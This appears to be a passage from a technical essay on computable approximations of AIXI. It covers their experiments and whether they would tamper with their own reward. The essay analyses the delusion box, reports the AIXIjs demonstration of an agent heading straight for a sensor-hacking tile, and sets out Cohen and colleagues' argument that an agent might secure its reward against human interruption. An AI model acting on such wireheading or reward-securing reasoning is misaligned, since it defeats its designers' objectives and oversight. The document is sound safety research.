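The proof sums prediction errors along the history that π itself produces, so it shows that the agent's value estimates become correct for the policy it follows, but not for policies it has never tried. Several safety arguments depend on how an agent values an action it has not yet taken.

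The other guarantee is that the agent is self-optimising, meaning that in every environment of the class, its long-run average reward approaches that of the best policy. This also requires the environment to be ergodic, meaning that some policy makes every possible stretch of n cycles occur infinitely often. This condition rules out traps. The theorem covers a countable set of models and an exact planner that looks ahead to the end of the agent's life.

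Context tree weighting in effect mixes uncountably many models, since a leaf's probability can be any number between 0 and 1. Veness and colleagues admit that their argument for MC-AIXI "isn't completely rigorous" for this reason. They defend it by noting that restricting the probabilities to a fine grid would give almost identical behavior. That seems reasonable, but the limited horizon is a bigger problem. The agent they ran looks at most 12 steps ahead, and the theorem does not cover such an agent even if it plans exactly.

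### What the agent learned to play

Veness and colleagues tested MC-AIXI on nine small problems that it had to learn from scratch. The agent first gathered experience while taking many random actions. They then switched exploration off and measured its average reward over 5,000 cycles. The table gives the resources MC-AIXI needed to play optimally or nearly so on the eight problems with a known optimum. The last column is for a simpler planner that samples the same number of futures but compares only the first actions and picks later actions in each future at random.

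| Problem | Context depth (bits) | Horizon | Cycles of experience | Simulations per decision | MC-AIXI's reward per cycle | Simpler planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1d maze | 32 | 10 | 5,000 | 250 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 96 | 8 | 2,500 | 500 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 96 | 5 | 25,000 | 25,000 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended tiger | 96 | 4 | 50,000 | 25,000 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 96 | 12 | 25,000 | 500 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
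| Tic-tac-toe | 64 | 9 | 500,000 | 2,500 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 32 | 4 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 42 | 2 | 5 million | 250 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

In the tiger problem, one door hides a tiger (reward −100) and the other a pot of gold (+10). Listening has a reward of −1 and gives the right answer 85 per cent of the time. The extended version raises the reward for the gold to 30, but the agent has to listen while sitting and then stand up before it can open a door. The simpler planner fails badly on this version because it picks later actions at random, and these almost never complete the sequence. It does about as well as ρUCT on most of the other problems, which suggests that those problems mainly test learning. In Kuhn poker, a three-card game, the agent came close to the best possible average of 1/18 per round without knowing the rules.

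MC-AIXI matched or beat two other learning algorithms, U-Tree and Active-LZ, on all of these. In a shorter paper by the same team, *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), MC-AIXI played biased rock-paper-scissors optimally within a million cycles, while Active-LZ still did not play optimally after a hundred million.

The ninth and hardest problem is a version of Pacman in which the agent perceives only the walls around it, any food or ghosts in its line of sight, the smell of nearby food, and whether a power pill is active. The game has about 10^60 underlying states, and nobody knows the best policy. With a horizon of four steps, MC-AIXI learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts. It did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long empty corridors. Its score kept improving with more experience and more simulations.

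None of these problems lets the agent tamper with its reward signal, so demonstrations of wireheading need other environments.

### How the agent differs from AIXI

The restricted model class is the most important difference from AIXI. Each cycle of the Pacman agent takes 26 bits, so a context of 96 bits covers less than four cycles. Earlier events can affect the agent's predictions about the current situation only if they affected recent percepts. Veness and colleagues expect the agent to do poorly wherever trees of limited depth predict poorly, and they think it is unrealistic to expect it to handle real images or sound.

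Context tree weighting gives every finite sequence of percepts a nonzero probability, and Everitt and colleagues' theorem on self-modification needs a premise of this kind. This property is much weaker than having every environment in the model class. If a lever changes the rewards a hundred cycles after someone pulls it, MC-AIXI will still give the resulting percepts a nonzero probability, but it will never learn what the lever does, however much evidence it gets.

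In the experiments, MC-AIXI plans between 2 and 12 cycles ahead, and this horizon moves forward with the agent. An ideal agent with a fixed lifespan plans to the end of it. MC-AIXI will never give up reward now for a larger reward beyond its horizon, even if its model predicts that reward correctly. A reward just beyond the horizon in one cycle starts to count in the next, so the agent may change its plan without learning anything new.

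Sampling adds error when MC-AIXI compares actions. The convergence result guarantees that this error vanishes in the limit, but 500 simulations are not guaranteed to find the better of two actions whose values are close. MC-AIXI is therefore not automatically ε-optimal in the sense Leike and Hutter study, even relative to its own model.

Each task encodes rewards in a fixed number of bits, from one in the grid to eight in Pacman, which limits how large a reward can be. Hutter also assumes bounded rewards for AIXI, but here the bound is explicit and set by whoever chose the encoding. The encoding may also include rewards that the task never gives. Tic-tac-toe has five possible rewards and uses three bits, which leaves three of the eight codes unused. The agent's model initially assigns these codes some probability, which experience lowers but never reduces to zero.

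Much of MC-AIXI's exploration consists of random actions. The agent can also explore to increase expected reward within its horizon, as AIXI does, but Veness and colleagues found that full Bayesian exploration required too much computation. They therefore made the agent act randomly with a probability that shrinks over time. Under their settings for tic-tac-toe, about 61 per cent of moves were still random after 500,000 cycles. Theorems about what a value-maximising agent would choose do not apply to random moves, so during training the agent can take an action that its own model correctly predicts will be harmful.

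### Richer models

Later work has mostly tried to enlarge the model class. *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng, 2022) replaces the last D bits with the answers to yes-or-no questions about the whole history, such as whether the observed infection rate is above some level. The agent can then remember a distant event if someone supplied a question about it. The paper proves that the agent's reward predictions converge quickly if the supplied questions are enough to describe the environment.

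In practice, the agent first selects a small set of questions that help predict rewards. This selection is a heuristic, so the agent may discard a question that the guarantee depends on.

Yang-Zhao and colleagues ran the agent on four simple problems, where it equalled or beat two baselines, and then on a simulated epidemic in a network of 1,133 people. At each step, the agent could quarantine a group, vaccinate a group or do nothing. It had 1,489 candidate questions to choose from. It learned sensible strategies and often ended the epidemic early, but with a strong vaccine it kept vaccinating people who could not benefit further. None of the candidate questions recorded the necessary part of the history, the designers explain, so more experience could not have fixed this.

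Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter (*Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents*, 2023) let a human operator add new models while the agent is running. The agent weights each model by how well it has predicted rewards. A new model has no record, so the agent treats it as having predicted exactly as well as the agent itself up to then. They prove that the total squared error in the agent's value estimates grows at most like k log N, where N is the number of models supplied and k is the number of times the best model changes. The theorem measures this error against a sequence of the supplied models, as if that sequence were the true environment. The agent's value estimates can therefore satisfy the bound and still be wrong if all the models are wrong in the same way.

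In the experiments, a program acted as the operator and added a better model every 4,000 steps. Over five runs per problem, the agent did far better than the two baselines on the taxi and epidemic problems. On rock-paper-scissors, its performance was unstable at first but optimal by the end. Yang-Zhao and colleagues note that the method shifts a huge burden of learning to the human expert.

How this agent combines its models also changes how it explores. Each model computes an action's value as if the agent would then follow that model's own policy, and the agent averages the results. This average leaves out the value of finding out which model is true. In the earlier two-button example, if programs A and B are the two models and the horizon is two steps, pressing right first is still worth 1.04. For pressing left first, A gives 1.0, but B gives 1.3, because the agent would press right next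 under B's policy. The weighted average is 1.06, so the agent presses left, whereas AIXI presses right. In the agent that Yang-Zhao and colleagues ran, each model was itself a mixture of trees, so the loss from averaging applies only to uncertainty between the supplied models.

A neural network trained to predict the output of randomly drawn programs could also take the place of ξ. The mixture over these programs gives the predictions with the lowest average loss, so a perfectly trained network would reproduce the mixture's predictions. Real training falls short of this minimum, and it can use only programs that produce their output within a time limit. A low average loss is also weak evidence that the network predicts well on any particular history, and an agent's deliberate actions may lead to histories that random programs almost never produce. The network only predicts, so an agent using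 it would still need a planner or a learned policy to choose actions.

### Agents that don't plan

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau and colleagues, 2023) changes the planner instead. Its agent, Self-AIXI, has one mixture over environments and another over policies, which it uses to predict its own future actions. It takes the action with the highest value, assuming it will then act as predicted. Since it improves on its predicted behaviour at every step, its policy should get better as its self-model learns the improved behaviour. Catt and colleagues state that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI and is self-optimising.

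This result depends on the agent's own policy being among the policies it considers, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* stresses. The condition is hard to meet because the policy depends on the mixture of policies that is supposed to contain it. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* analyzes Self-AIXI with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that may use the device. Although Self-AIXI models itself, it is not an embedded agent, because it keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment.

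Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, judge that the original convergence proof relies on unjustified assumptions. They repair it by making Self-AIXI act randomly at a small fixed rate. The value of its policy then eventually comes within some ε of the optimum, where ε depends on that rate. Self-AIXI is still uncomputable when defined with the universal ξ, so a program could only run a version with smaller mixtures.

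Kim and Lee's own agent, AIQI, has no model of the environment. Given the history, it predicts the total reward that will follow each candidate action and takes the action with the highest prediction, apart from occasional random actions. They prove that, with suitable settings, the value of its policy eventually stays within ε of the best possible in every environment of the class, again provided that its predictors include the correct one for its own behaviour. AIXI lacks this property for small ε, as does every agent that never acts randomly.

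AIQI does worse than AIXI when it learns from someone else's behaviour. Kim and Lee prove this with a game in which pressing button 1 at every move earns a reward of 1 at the end. Starting with any other button earns a small guaranteed reward, say 0.2, and starting with button 1 but later pressing another earns nothing. Suppose the data come from a player who, after starting with button 1, completes the sequence only one time in ten. AIQI learns that starting with button 1 is worth 0.1 and avoids it. An agent that learned the rules of the game would see that it can keep pressing button 1. AIQI is therefore not self-optimising in the sense that AIXI is.

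Kim and Lee also built a computable version of AIQI that predicts with context tree weighting, and compared it with MC-AIXI on rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4 × 4 grid, with eight runs of each. Given the same computing time, AIQI earned more reward on all three because it uses none of that time for search. MC-AIXI had only 40 simulations per decision in the grid, against 500 in the original experiments, and only 10,000 cycles of poker, where it had previously needed 5 million. Kim and Lee acknowledge that MC-AIXI can play optimally with far more computation.

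The optimality theorem for AIQI does not cover the version used in the experiments. If each step of delay reduces a reward's value to 0.9 of what it was, and ε is 0.1, the theorem requires AIQI to predict rewards over 66 steps, distinguish 1,000 levels of total reward and explore at most 0.1 per cent of the time. In the experiments, AIQI looked 2 to 12 steps ahead, distinguished 9 or 13 levels and explored at least 1 per cent of the time.

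## Whether approximations take over their own reward signal

An agent wireheads when it raises its reward signal by interfering with the signal instead of doing the task. This differs from exploiting a badly chosen task. Ring and Orseau mention a robot that earns reward for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, and soon learns to drive in circles. The robot isn't wireheading, because it earns its reward under the rules as written, without tampering with the signal.

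Ring and Orseau's wireheading argument does not use ξ, so it could also apply to AIXItl and MC-AIXI. Whether it does depends on what those agents can learn about an opportunity to take over their reward signal and whether they would find it.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau split the environment into an inner environment, which contains the task, and a delusion box, which every percept passes through on its way to the agent. One part of each action acts on the inner environment, and the other is a program that the box runs on the percept. At first the box leaves every percept unchanged. The inner environment has no access to the program, so it cannot respond to it. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the agent's best program replaces every reward with 1.

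The agent has to learn that the box exists. Let p be the probability it gives to this, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects per cycle if there is a box and it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least p, because the agent gets 1 if the box exists and can't get less than 0 if it doesn't. For the alternative, Ring and Orseau make the most generous assumption, that the agent would earn the full reward of 1 in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box whenever

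$$p>p\,\bar r+(1-p),\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

The agent must have started using the box by this point, and it may well start earlier. Suppose instead that honest work earns a reward of r̄ whether or not there is a box, and that a failed attempt to use one earns zero. Then using the box is better as soon as p exceeds r̄.

| Reward r̄ without the box | Ring and Orseau's threshold | Threshold if work always pays r̄ |
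|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

An agent that can try the box once and go back to work if nothing happens needs even less confidence. With a horizon of m cycles and r̄ = 0.5, one trial is worthwhile if p exceeds 1/(m + 1), which is about 9 per cent for ten cycles and 0.1 per cent for a thousand. An agent with a long horizon is therefore willing to test quite unlikely ways of interfering with its reward.

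Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" supported by "arguments", and reserve the words "theorem" and "proof" for more rigorous results. The arithmetic above is sound, but the assumption that exploration has already made p high enough is informal.

The argument also holds when the agent makes some error in planning. Once p is above the threshold, using the box is better by at least p(2 − r̄) − 1 per cycle. With p = 0.95 and r̄ = 0.5, this margin is 0.425, so an ε-optimal agent must use the box unless its ε is large. With r̄ = 0.9, the guaranteed margin is only 0.045. An agent that already does well at its task gains little from the box, so a small planning error might keep it working on the task instead.

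### Agents that seek goals or predictions

Other kinds of agent have the same weakness. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 when its observations indicate that it has reached its goal, and each cycle of delay halves the value of that utility. The agent can program the box to produce those observations. If the shortest convincing sequence takes n cycles and actually reaching the goal takes l, the agent uses the box once p exceeds 2^(n−l), if not earlier. With n = 3 and l = 10, this threshold is 1/128. It is low because the agent discounts delay so steeply, and it rises to 1 if both routes take equally long.

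Their prediction-seeking agent earns utility for each correct prediction of its next observation. A predictor that gives the true environment a prior probability of 2^(−k) makes about k errors before learning it. If the true environment has a prior probability of 2^(−40), but all environments with a box together have 2^(−10), the agent makes about 40 errors before it identifies its environment but only about 10 before it becomes convinced that there is a box. It then programs the box to output something predictable. MC-AIXI's context trees would easily predict such a sequence. After 20 identical bits, the counting rule gives the next bit less than a 2.5 per cent chance of being different.

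These two agents have to replace their observations and so can no longer observe the world, whereas the reward-maximising agent only has to replace its reward. Of the four agents Ring and Orseau consider, only the knowledge-seeking agent does not use the box constantly.

### What the argument needs

For a computable agent to use the box for the reason Ring and Orseau give, four things must be true:

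- The agent can represent an environment in which some action raises the reward signal directly.
- Its experience makes that environment probable enough.
- Its horizon reaches the resulting reward.
- Its planner finds the action and chooses it.

Tampering also depends on the physical setup. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that it can occur when an agent acts to optimise its reward in the same environment that computes the reward. MC-AIXI's nine test problems do not meet this condition, so the absence of tampering in them is no evidence that MC-AIXI would leave a delusion box alone.

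### AIXItl and rewards that are easy to prove

AIXItl evaluates policies by their value under ξ, which includes every computable environment with a delusion box. Its horizon can extend to the end of its life. It is uncertain whether any program within AIXItl's limits can justify claiming a high enough value for using the box.

For a simple box, a candidate only has to simulate a short environment program that fits the history and contains the box, and claim the rewards the box would bring. A candidate that planned to tamper with a real computer would have a much harder task, because its environment program would have to reproduce every percept the agent has received and also describe the reward hardware.

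The need for proof can lead AIXItl to avoid a box that AIXI would use, or to use one that AIXI would avoid. Suppose the agent must choose between work and the box for the next ten cycles. Work gives a reward of 0.5 per cycle whether or not the box exists. Choosing the box gives 1 per cycle if it exists and 0 if it doesn't. Two environment programs fit the history, one with a box and one without. The shorter program has 10 bits and the longer has 12, so the shorter has probability 0.8. The values below are in units of 1/4096, the weight of the longer program.

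| | True value of work | True value of the box | AIXItl's best claim for work | AIXItl's best claim for the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box probable, but too slow to simulate | 25 | 40 | 5 | 0 |
| Box improbable, but the reward from work is hard to prove | 25 | 10 | 8 | 10 |

In the first row, AIXI uses the box and AIXItl works. No candidate can run the box program in time or find a shortcut, so none can justify any claim about the rewards in that environment. In the second row, AIXI works, but AIXItl uses the box because candidates can justify only about a third of what work is really worth.

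The second kind of error is more worrying for safety. A constant reward of 1 is about the easiest to prove things about, while the reward from playing a difficult game well may be very hard to prove. Whenever the box is simple and the task is hard, AIXItl is more prone to wireheading than AIXI. This follows from how AIXItl compares claims, but nobody has observed it.

Requiring proof does not necessarily make an agent harder to corrupt. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is useful, but Ring and Orseau note that this would not prevent it from using the box. The same goes for AIXItl, because it must prove that the reward signal will be high, and with the box this is true.

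AIXItl chooses a new program in every cycle, which gives some accidental protection against tampering that takes several steps. If the first steps earn no reward, AIXItl may abandon the plan halfway for a program with a higher claimed value, as it abandoned the crop in the earlier example.

None of this protection lasts as AIXItl's limits on length, time and proofs grow. At any fixed history where using the box is AIXI's single best action, AIXItl also uses it once these limits are large enough. Katayama's UCAI needs no such limits. Its language can easily express an environment with a box that writes a constant reward, so UCAI would use that box as soon as its belief passed the threshold.

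### MC-AIXI and an untested button

Nothing in MC-AIXI corresponds to p. Its context trees only count reward bits and do not distinguish reward for work from reward for tampering. If pressing a button overwrites the reward signal with 1, the trees treat pressing it as an action that yields high reward.

A small model shows how much evidence MC-AIXI needs. Suppose the agent mixes only two trees, one that ignores the context and one that conditions on the current action. The agent has worked for 20 cycles and never pressed the button. The tree that conditions on the action has no data on pressing, so it predicts a reward for pressing with probability one half. The other tree predicts the same reward for pressing as for working.

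| Rewards in 20 cycles of work | Predicted chance of reward from work | Predicted chance from the button | Rewarded presses before it expects more from the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 18 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 4 |

An agent doing badly at its task tries the button unprompted because it expects more reward from an unknown action than from the task. An agent doing well has no such reason, and needs several lucky presses before it prefers the button. This resembles Ring and Orseau's thresholds, which also rise with r̄, but here the agent learns from its own presses, not by reasoning about how rewards reach it.

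### A box that pays at once and a box that pays later

The delay before a box gives reward strongly affects MC-AIXI. For example, an agent might have an 8-bit context and a horizon of three cycles. Each cycle has one action bit (work or press), one observation bit that shows whether a light is on, and one reward bit, so the context covers the current action and roughly the two cycles before it. Working gives a reward half of the time.

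If the button gives a reward of 1 immediately, three presses are worth 3 and three cycles of work are worth 1.5. The context contains the action that causes the reward, so the trees can represent the effect exactly, and the planner needs very few simulations to find it. After a few random presses, the agent presses the button in every cycle, so Ring and Orseau's conclusion holds.

Now suppose that a press made while the light is off gives no reward. Five cycles after any press, the light comes on and stays on for 20 cycles, during which every press gives a reward of 1. An agent with a horizon of three would not press the button even if it knew these rules, because pressing and then working is worth 1.0, while working throughout is worth 1.5. It would need a horizon of seven to prefer pressing. MC-AIXI also can't learn the rules, because the press that caused the light to come on has dropped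 out of the context by the time it does.

The agent can still end up in the box by accident. A random press turns on the light five cycles later, and another random press while the light is on earns a reward. The trees can represent the link between this second press and the reward because the light is in the context. Once the agent has learned this link, three presses under the light are worth 3, so it keeps pressing. Each press extends how long the light stays on, so the agent stays in the box for good, without having planned to enter it or learned how it got there.

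Such accidents are rare when they require longer sequences of actions. For the 4 × 4 grid, Veness and colleagues started with a 90 per cent chance of a random action and lowered it by 0.01 per cent of its value each cycle. With four possible actions, random choice would produce a given sequence of five about once in the agent's life, and the chance of it ever producing a given sequence of ten is about one in 3,000. A hack that takes ten exact steps and gives reward only at the end would therefore probably stay undiscovered unless the agent could use its model to work out some of the steps.

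A box that could write the reward bits directly could also send codes that the task never uses. In tic-tac-toe, the highest unused code stands for a reward of 4, twice the reward for winning.

### The AIXIjs demonstration

The one published demonstration of wireheading by an implemented agent related to MC-AIXI is in *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), a master's thesis. It describes a program that runs AIXI-like agents in a web browser. Most of the experiments take place in a 10 × 10 maze where the agent has five actions. A hidden dispenser gives a reward of 100 with probability 0.75 in each cycle that the agent stands on it, and the agent receives a penalty of 1 for moving between other tiles.

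For the wireheading demonstration, Aslanides added a tile that modifies the agent's sensors. Once the agent has visited it, the reward in every percept is the largest whole number that JavaScript handles safely, about 10^16. The agent was AIξ, which mixes over a limited class of environments and plans with ρUCT, here with a horizon of six steps. It first searched for the dispenser as usual. When the special tile came within its horizon, it abandoned the search and went straight to the tile. After that, it had no reason to do anything useful, since every action gave the maximum reward.

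The AIXIjs demonstration confirms that an approximate planner is good enough for wireheading, but the setup made the task easy. The usual model class in these experiments contains environments that differ only in where the dispenser is. The agent headed for the special tile before it had ever stood on it, so its models must already have included what the tile does. It therefore started with a belief that Ring and Orseau's agent has to acquire. MC-AIXI's own learning method, context tree weighting, also remains untested, because AIXIjs had no finished version of it. Aslanides considered it too slow a learner to be useful.

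The size of the reward also helped. Under the usual settings the planner samples 600 futures per decision, and if one of them reaches the tile, the average for that first move rises above 10^13, far more than any ordinary reward could produce. The only difficulty is finding the tile. If it is six steps away by a single route, a random sequence of six moves has a 1 in 15,625 chance of reaching it, so 600 random futures would find it only about 4 per cent of the time. From three steps away they would almost certainly find it. A tile that paid only slightly more than the dispenser would be a better test of how sampling errors affect the choice.

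Another experiment in the thesis measures the effect of delay, although it has no box. The agent knows the environment exactly, and can either take a reward of 4 at once or go without for several steps to collect 1,000. It found the better policy only with a horizon of at least six steps. Even with a horizon of six, it never found the distant reward when Aslanides set the planner to explore too little, and found it only some of the time when he set it to explore too much. The same limits would apply to a box with a delayed payoff.

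### Why Hutter expected AIXI to resist

Hutter considered the problem in 2003 and was less worried about direct tampering. He expected that a sufficiently intelligent agent might manipulate or threaten the people who reward it. If no people are involved and the reward serves the agent's survival, he wrote, AIXI might be able to hack its reward directly but would "probably resist", because hacking would be unlikely to help it survive in the long run. He compared this to the way most people avoid hard drugs because of the consequences.

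Ring and Orseau also compare their box to drug use, but note a difference that answers Hutter. The agent in the box can still reason and receive information about the world, because it needs to change only the reward. It can get the maximum reward while looking after itself, so concern for long-run reward gives it no reason to stay out of the box.

Hutter's remark is right about hacks that do ruin the agent, if its horizon is long enough. Suppose a hack gives a reward of 1 per cycle for s cycles and then shuts the agent down, while honest work gives 0.5 per cycle. An agent with a horizon of 1,000 cycles refuses the hack unless it lasts more than 500. With a horizon of 12 cycles, the longest in the MC-AIXI experiments, the agent accepts a hack that lasts seven, and with a horizon of three it accepts one that lasts two. Because of its short horizon, MC-AIXI would therefore accept self-destructive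 hacks that AIXI would refuse.

### How an agent might come to believe in the box

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) explains how ordinary training might give an advanced agent the belief that Ring and Orseau assume. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen illustrates the argument with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the display, and the agent receives the number as its reward.

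The agent must learn what its reward depends on. The reward might equal the number on the display or the number the camera sees, and the two have matched in every cycle so far. The agent can test which hypothesis is right by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If the display reads 0.6 and the agent receives 1, the camera hypothesis is right, and the agent has also learned how to get the maximum reward. No observation can refute the hypothesis that the reward is the signal the agent receives, because the agent never observes any other reward.

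The argument depends on several assumptions about the agent and its situation:

- The agent is at least as good as a human at thinking of hypotheses about its environment.
- It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally.
- It has no strong built-in bias towards the hypothesis its designers intended.
- Testing the hypotheses costs little.
- Its actions are varied enough that some way of intervening probably exists.
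- It can outplay people who try to stop it.

The argument's most alarming conclusion depends on the last assumption. The University of Oxford's *future ai could present a serious danger to humans* reports that such an agent would compete with people for resources such as energy and leave them too little to grow food. This harm comes from the agent trying to secure its reward against every possible interruption, not from merely holding up a card.

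AIXI itself fits most of the assumptions about reasoning. Both hypotheses are computable, so ξ includes them, and how much it favours one over the other depends on the lengths of their programs. If the camera hypothesis needed a program ten bits longer, AIXI would initially give it about a thousandth of the other's weight. By the earlier calculation, giving up one cycle of ordinary reward to run a test would then be worthwhile with a horizon of a little over a thousand cycles. An agent that looked only 12 cycles ahead would need to give the camera hypothesis a probability of almost 8 per cent for the same test to be worthwhile.

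The first assumption is doubtful for AIXItl. Its candidate programs can represent the camera hypothesis only if they can simulate a world with a camera in it, and no practical limits on program length and computation time would allow that. MC-AIXI predicts the bits it receives and has no hypotheses about displays or cameras. It also had only two to nine actions in each of its test problems, so it lacked the varied actions that Cohen and colleagues assume. It might still learn by trial and error that holding up the card increases its reward, but it would not predict this before trying it.

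Cohen excludes programs such as AlphaGo from the wireheading argument. In the interview, he points out that they are given the rules of the game as a model and don't have to learn what their actions do. A planner with a fixed model of Go has no hypothesis in which a move changes the scoring program, so it doesn't meet the argument's first condition, however well it plays.

The hosts of Hear This Idea raise a more general objection with Cohen, that it may be wrong to say that trained models "get" reward or automatically want it. Training uses reward to adjust a system's behaviour, and the resulting system need not contain any estimate of future reward. This is a serious objection to applying the argument to every system trained by reinforcement learning, but it doesn't apply to AIXItl or MC-AIXI, which both explicitly estimate future reward and choose the action with the highest estimate.

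### Learners without a model of the environment

A model-free learner estimates how much reward follows each action without predicting what the environment will do. It doesn't fit the first assumption of Cohen and colleagues, since it forms no hypotheses about the environment. It cannot deduce that an action would give it control of its reward, so it has to try the action by chance first.

Aslanides's experiment with Q-learning, a standard model-free method, gives some idea of how long that can take. In the same kind of maze, with 5 per cent random actions, the agent rarely found the dispenser, and its average reward was still negative after 200 cycles. It would presumably have been no better at finding the tile that rewrites rewards, which the agent with a model walked straight to.

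A model-free learner that finds a box by chance may learn to use it where MC-AIXI cannot. Suppose Kim and Lee's agent AIQI looks 12 cycles ahead and faces the button with the five-cycle delay. After some random presses, it learns to press whenever the light is on. From then on, pressing in the dark yields a total reward of about 8.5 over the next 12 cycles, compared with 6 for working. AIQI associates that total directly with the press, so it can learn the press's value even though the press has left the context by the time the reward arrives.

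After enough accidental presses, AIQI would therefore learn to switch on the box. MC-AIXI with the same 8-bit context would not, even with a 12-cycle horizon, because its model cannot connect the press with the light.

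## Whether agents designed not to wirehead keep their guarantees

Several researchers have designed variants of AIXI that should not tamper with their reward signal. Some of these agents value something other than reward, and others are cautious or confined. The arguments for their safety mostly assume unlimited computation, as AIXI's definition does, so a computable version might perform its task well but lose the safety guarantee.

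Guarantees for agents designed not to wirehead are more fragile than the wireheading argument in some respects but not others. One reason to expect them to be more fragile is that a safety proof usually needs all its assumptions to hold, while a reward-maximising agent needs only one workable way to tamper.

### Agents that seek knowledge

The knowledge-seeking agent of Ring and Orseau receives no reward. Its utility is −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the prior probability of its whole history at some chosen later time. This probability falls as the history rules out environments, so the agent looks for percepts that rule out as many as possible. Suppose eight equally probable environments remain, all containing a delusion box. All eight will still remain if the agent programs the box to output a constant, but if it leaves the box alone and explores, it may rule out seven of them, which cuts ρ(h) to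 an eighth of what it would otherwise be.

Ring and Orseau conclude that the optimal knowledge-seeking agent "will not consistently use" the delusion box, which doesn't rule out occasional use. Their argument assumes the agent already knows the true environment when it predicts the results of its actions. They expect an agent that still has to learn the environment to behave similarly, but don't prove it.

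They also treat environments as deterministic programs. In a noisy environment, an improbable percept may not be informative. An entropy-seeking agent gets utility from improbable percepts, while an information-seeking agent gets it from changes in its beliefs about which environment is true. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), notes that the two coincide for deterministic environments but that noise distracts the entropy-seeking agent. A source of 16 equally likely symbols gives that agent 4 bits of utility every cycle, forever. An information-seeking agent that knows the symbols are random gets no utility from them.

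Aslanides tested this in AIXIjs by placing a tile that emits random percepts next to the agent's starting point. His two entropy-seeking agents, Shannon and Square, stopped exploring and watched the noise. His information-seeking agent, Kullback-Leibler, explored normally. He also ran all three in the ordinary maze with two models. With one model, the agent assumes there is a single dispenser and is uncertain only about its location, while with the other it has a separate belief about each tile. The table gives the average share of reachable tiles that each agent visited in 200 cycles, over 50 runs.

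| Agent | Separate belief about each tile | Single dispenser, unknown location |
|---|---|---|
| Kullback-Leibler | 98.8% | 77.2% |
| Square | 86.9% | 66.2% |
| Shannon | 72.7% | 65.9% |

Once the Kullback-Leibler agent with the single-dispenser model finds the dispenser, it has nothing more to learn under that model. Every action then has a value of zero, so the agent wanders at random. If the maze contained a delusion box, the agent would have no reason to avoid it. Ring and Orseau's argument requires that the agent always has something left to learn, which can fail to hold when the model class is small.

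A restricted class can also make noise appear informative, at least for a while. Under MC-AIXI's counting rule, the first bit that an information-seeking agent sees in a new context carries about 0.44 bits of information about the probability of a 1 in that context, even if the source is pure noise. After ten 0s and ten 1s in that context, the next bit carries only about 0.03 bits. An agent that kept separate counts for each of the roughly one million 20-bit contexts would be much easier to distract, because after 100,000 random bits, more than nine in ten new bits would still fall in a context without counts. Context tree weighting mostly avoids this problem because it gives small trees most of the weight.

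For an entropy-seeking agent, a restricted model class can reverse the conclusion about the delusion box. Suppose the agent programs the box to encrypt a clock's readings. Under the universal prior, the output soon carries no new information because a short program predicts it. Context trees cannot represent the cipher, so the output looks random to an agent that learns with them, however long it continues. An entropy-seeking agent would therefore keep the box running, while an information-seeking agent using the same trees would stop once its counts had settled. Nobody has run this experiment, but the result follows from what the trees can represent.

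Unfortunately, the entropy-seeking agent is also easier to compute than the one that seeks information gain. Context tree weighting gives the probability of a history directly, but computing information gain requires tracking how the agent's belief shifts between models. In AIXIjs, this tracking multiplied the worst-case planning time by the number of models.

One flaw does disappear with approximation. Because some probability is missing from ξ, a history can be improbable even if the agent learns nothing from it. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) gives an example with two environments in which an agent that doesn't correct for the missing probability may never take the one action that distinguishes them. An agent using MC-AIXI's context trees cannot have this flaw, because they leave no probability missing.

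### Utility defined over a learned model

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) defines an agent's utility in terms of the state of the world, according to a model the agent learns, instead of its observations. If an agent meant to tidy a room covers its camera with a picture of a tidy room, a good model represents both the picture and the mess behind it, so the utility stays low. Hibbard supports the proposal with two simple examples, not a general theorem, and notes that such utility functions must rest on assumptions about the environment. In his book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the agent may still experiment with a delusion box to learn how it works.

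In the short note *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) concedes that the agent needs an accurate model, but replies that an agent with an inaccurate one would fail in much simpler ways. For example, it might mistake a pistol for a hair dryer and shoot itself.

This reply is convincing only for errors that ordinary experience exposes. A model can correctly predict everything the agent has seen and still be wrong about the agent's sensors, because a working sensor always matches what it measures. For example, a heating robot might have two candidate models, one with a single variable for the temperature and another with separate variables for the room and the thermometer. If the second model needs five more bits, it starts with 1/32 of the first one's weight, and normal operation never changes that ratio. The robot therefore keeps giving more weight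 to the first model, which wrongly predicts that holding a match to the thermometer warms the room.

Limits on model size therefore push this design towards wireheading, because they favour the single variable. Experience can correct the error only if the thermometer fails while other observations reveal the room's true temperature. MC-AIXI has a more basic problem because its context trees contain nothing that represents a room, so one could not define Hibbard's utility function over them.

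### Treating reward as evidence

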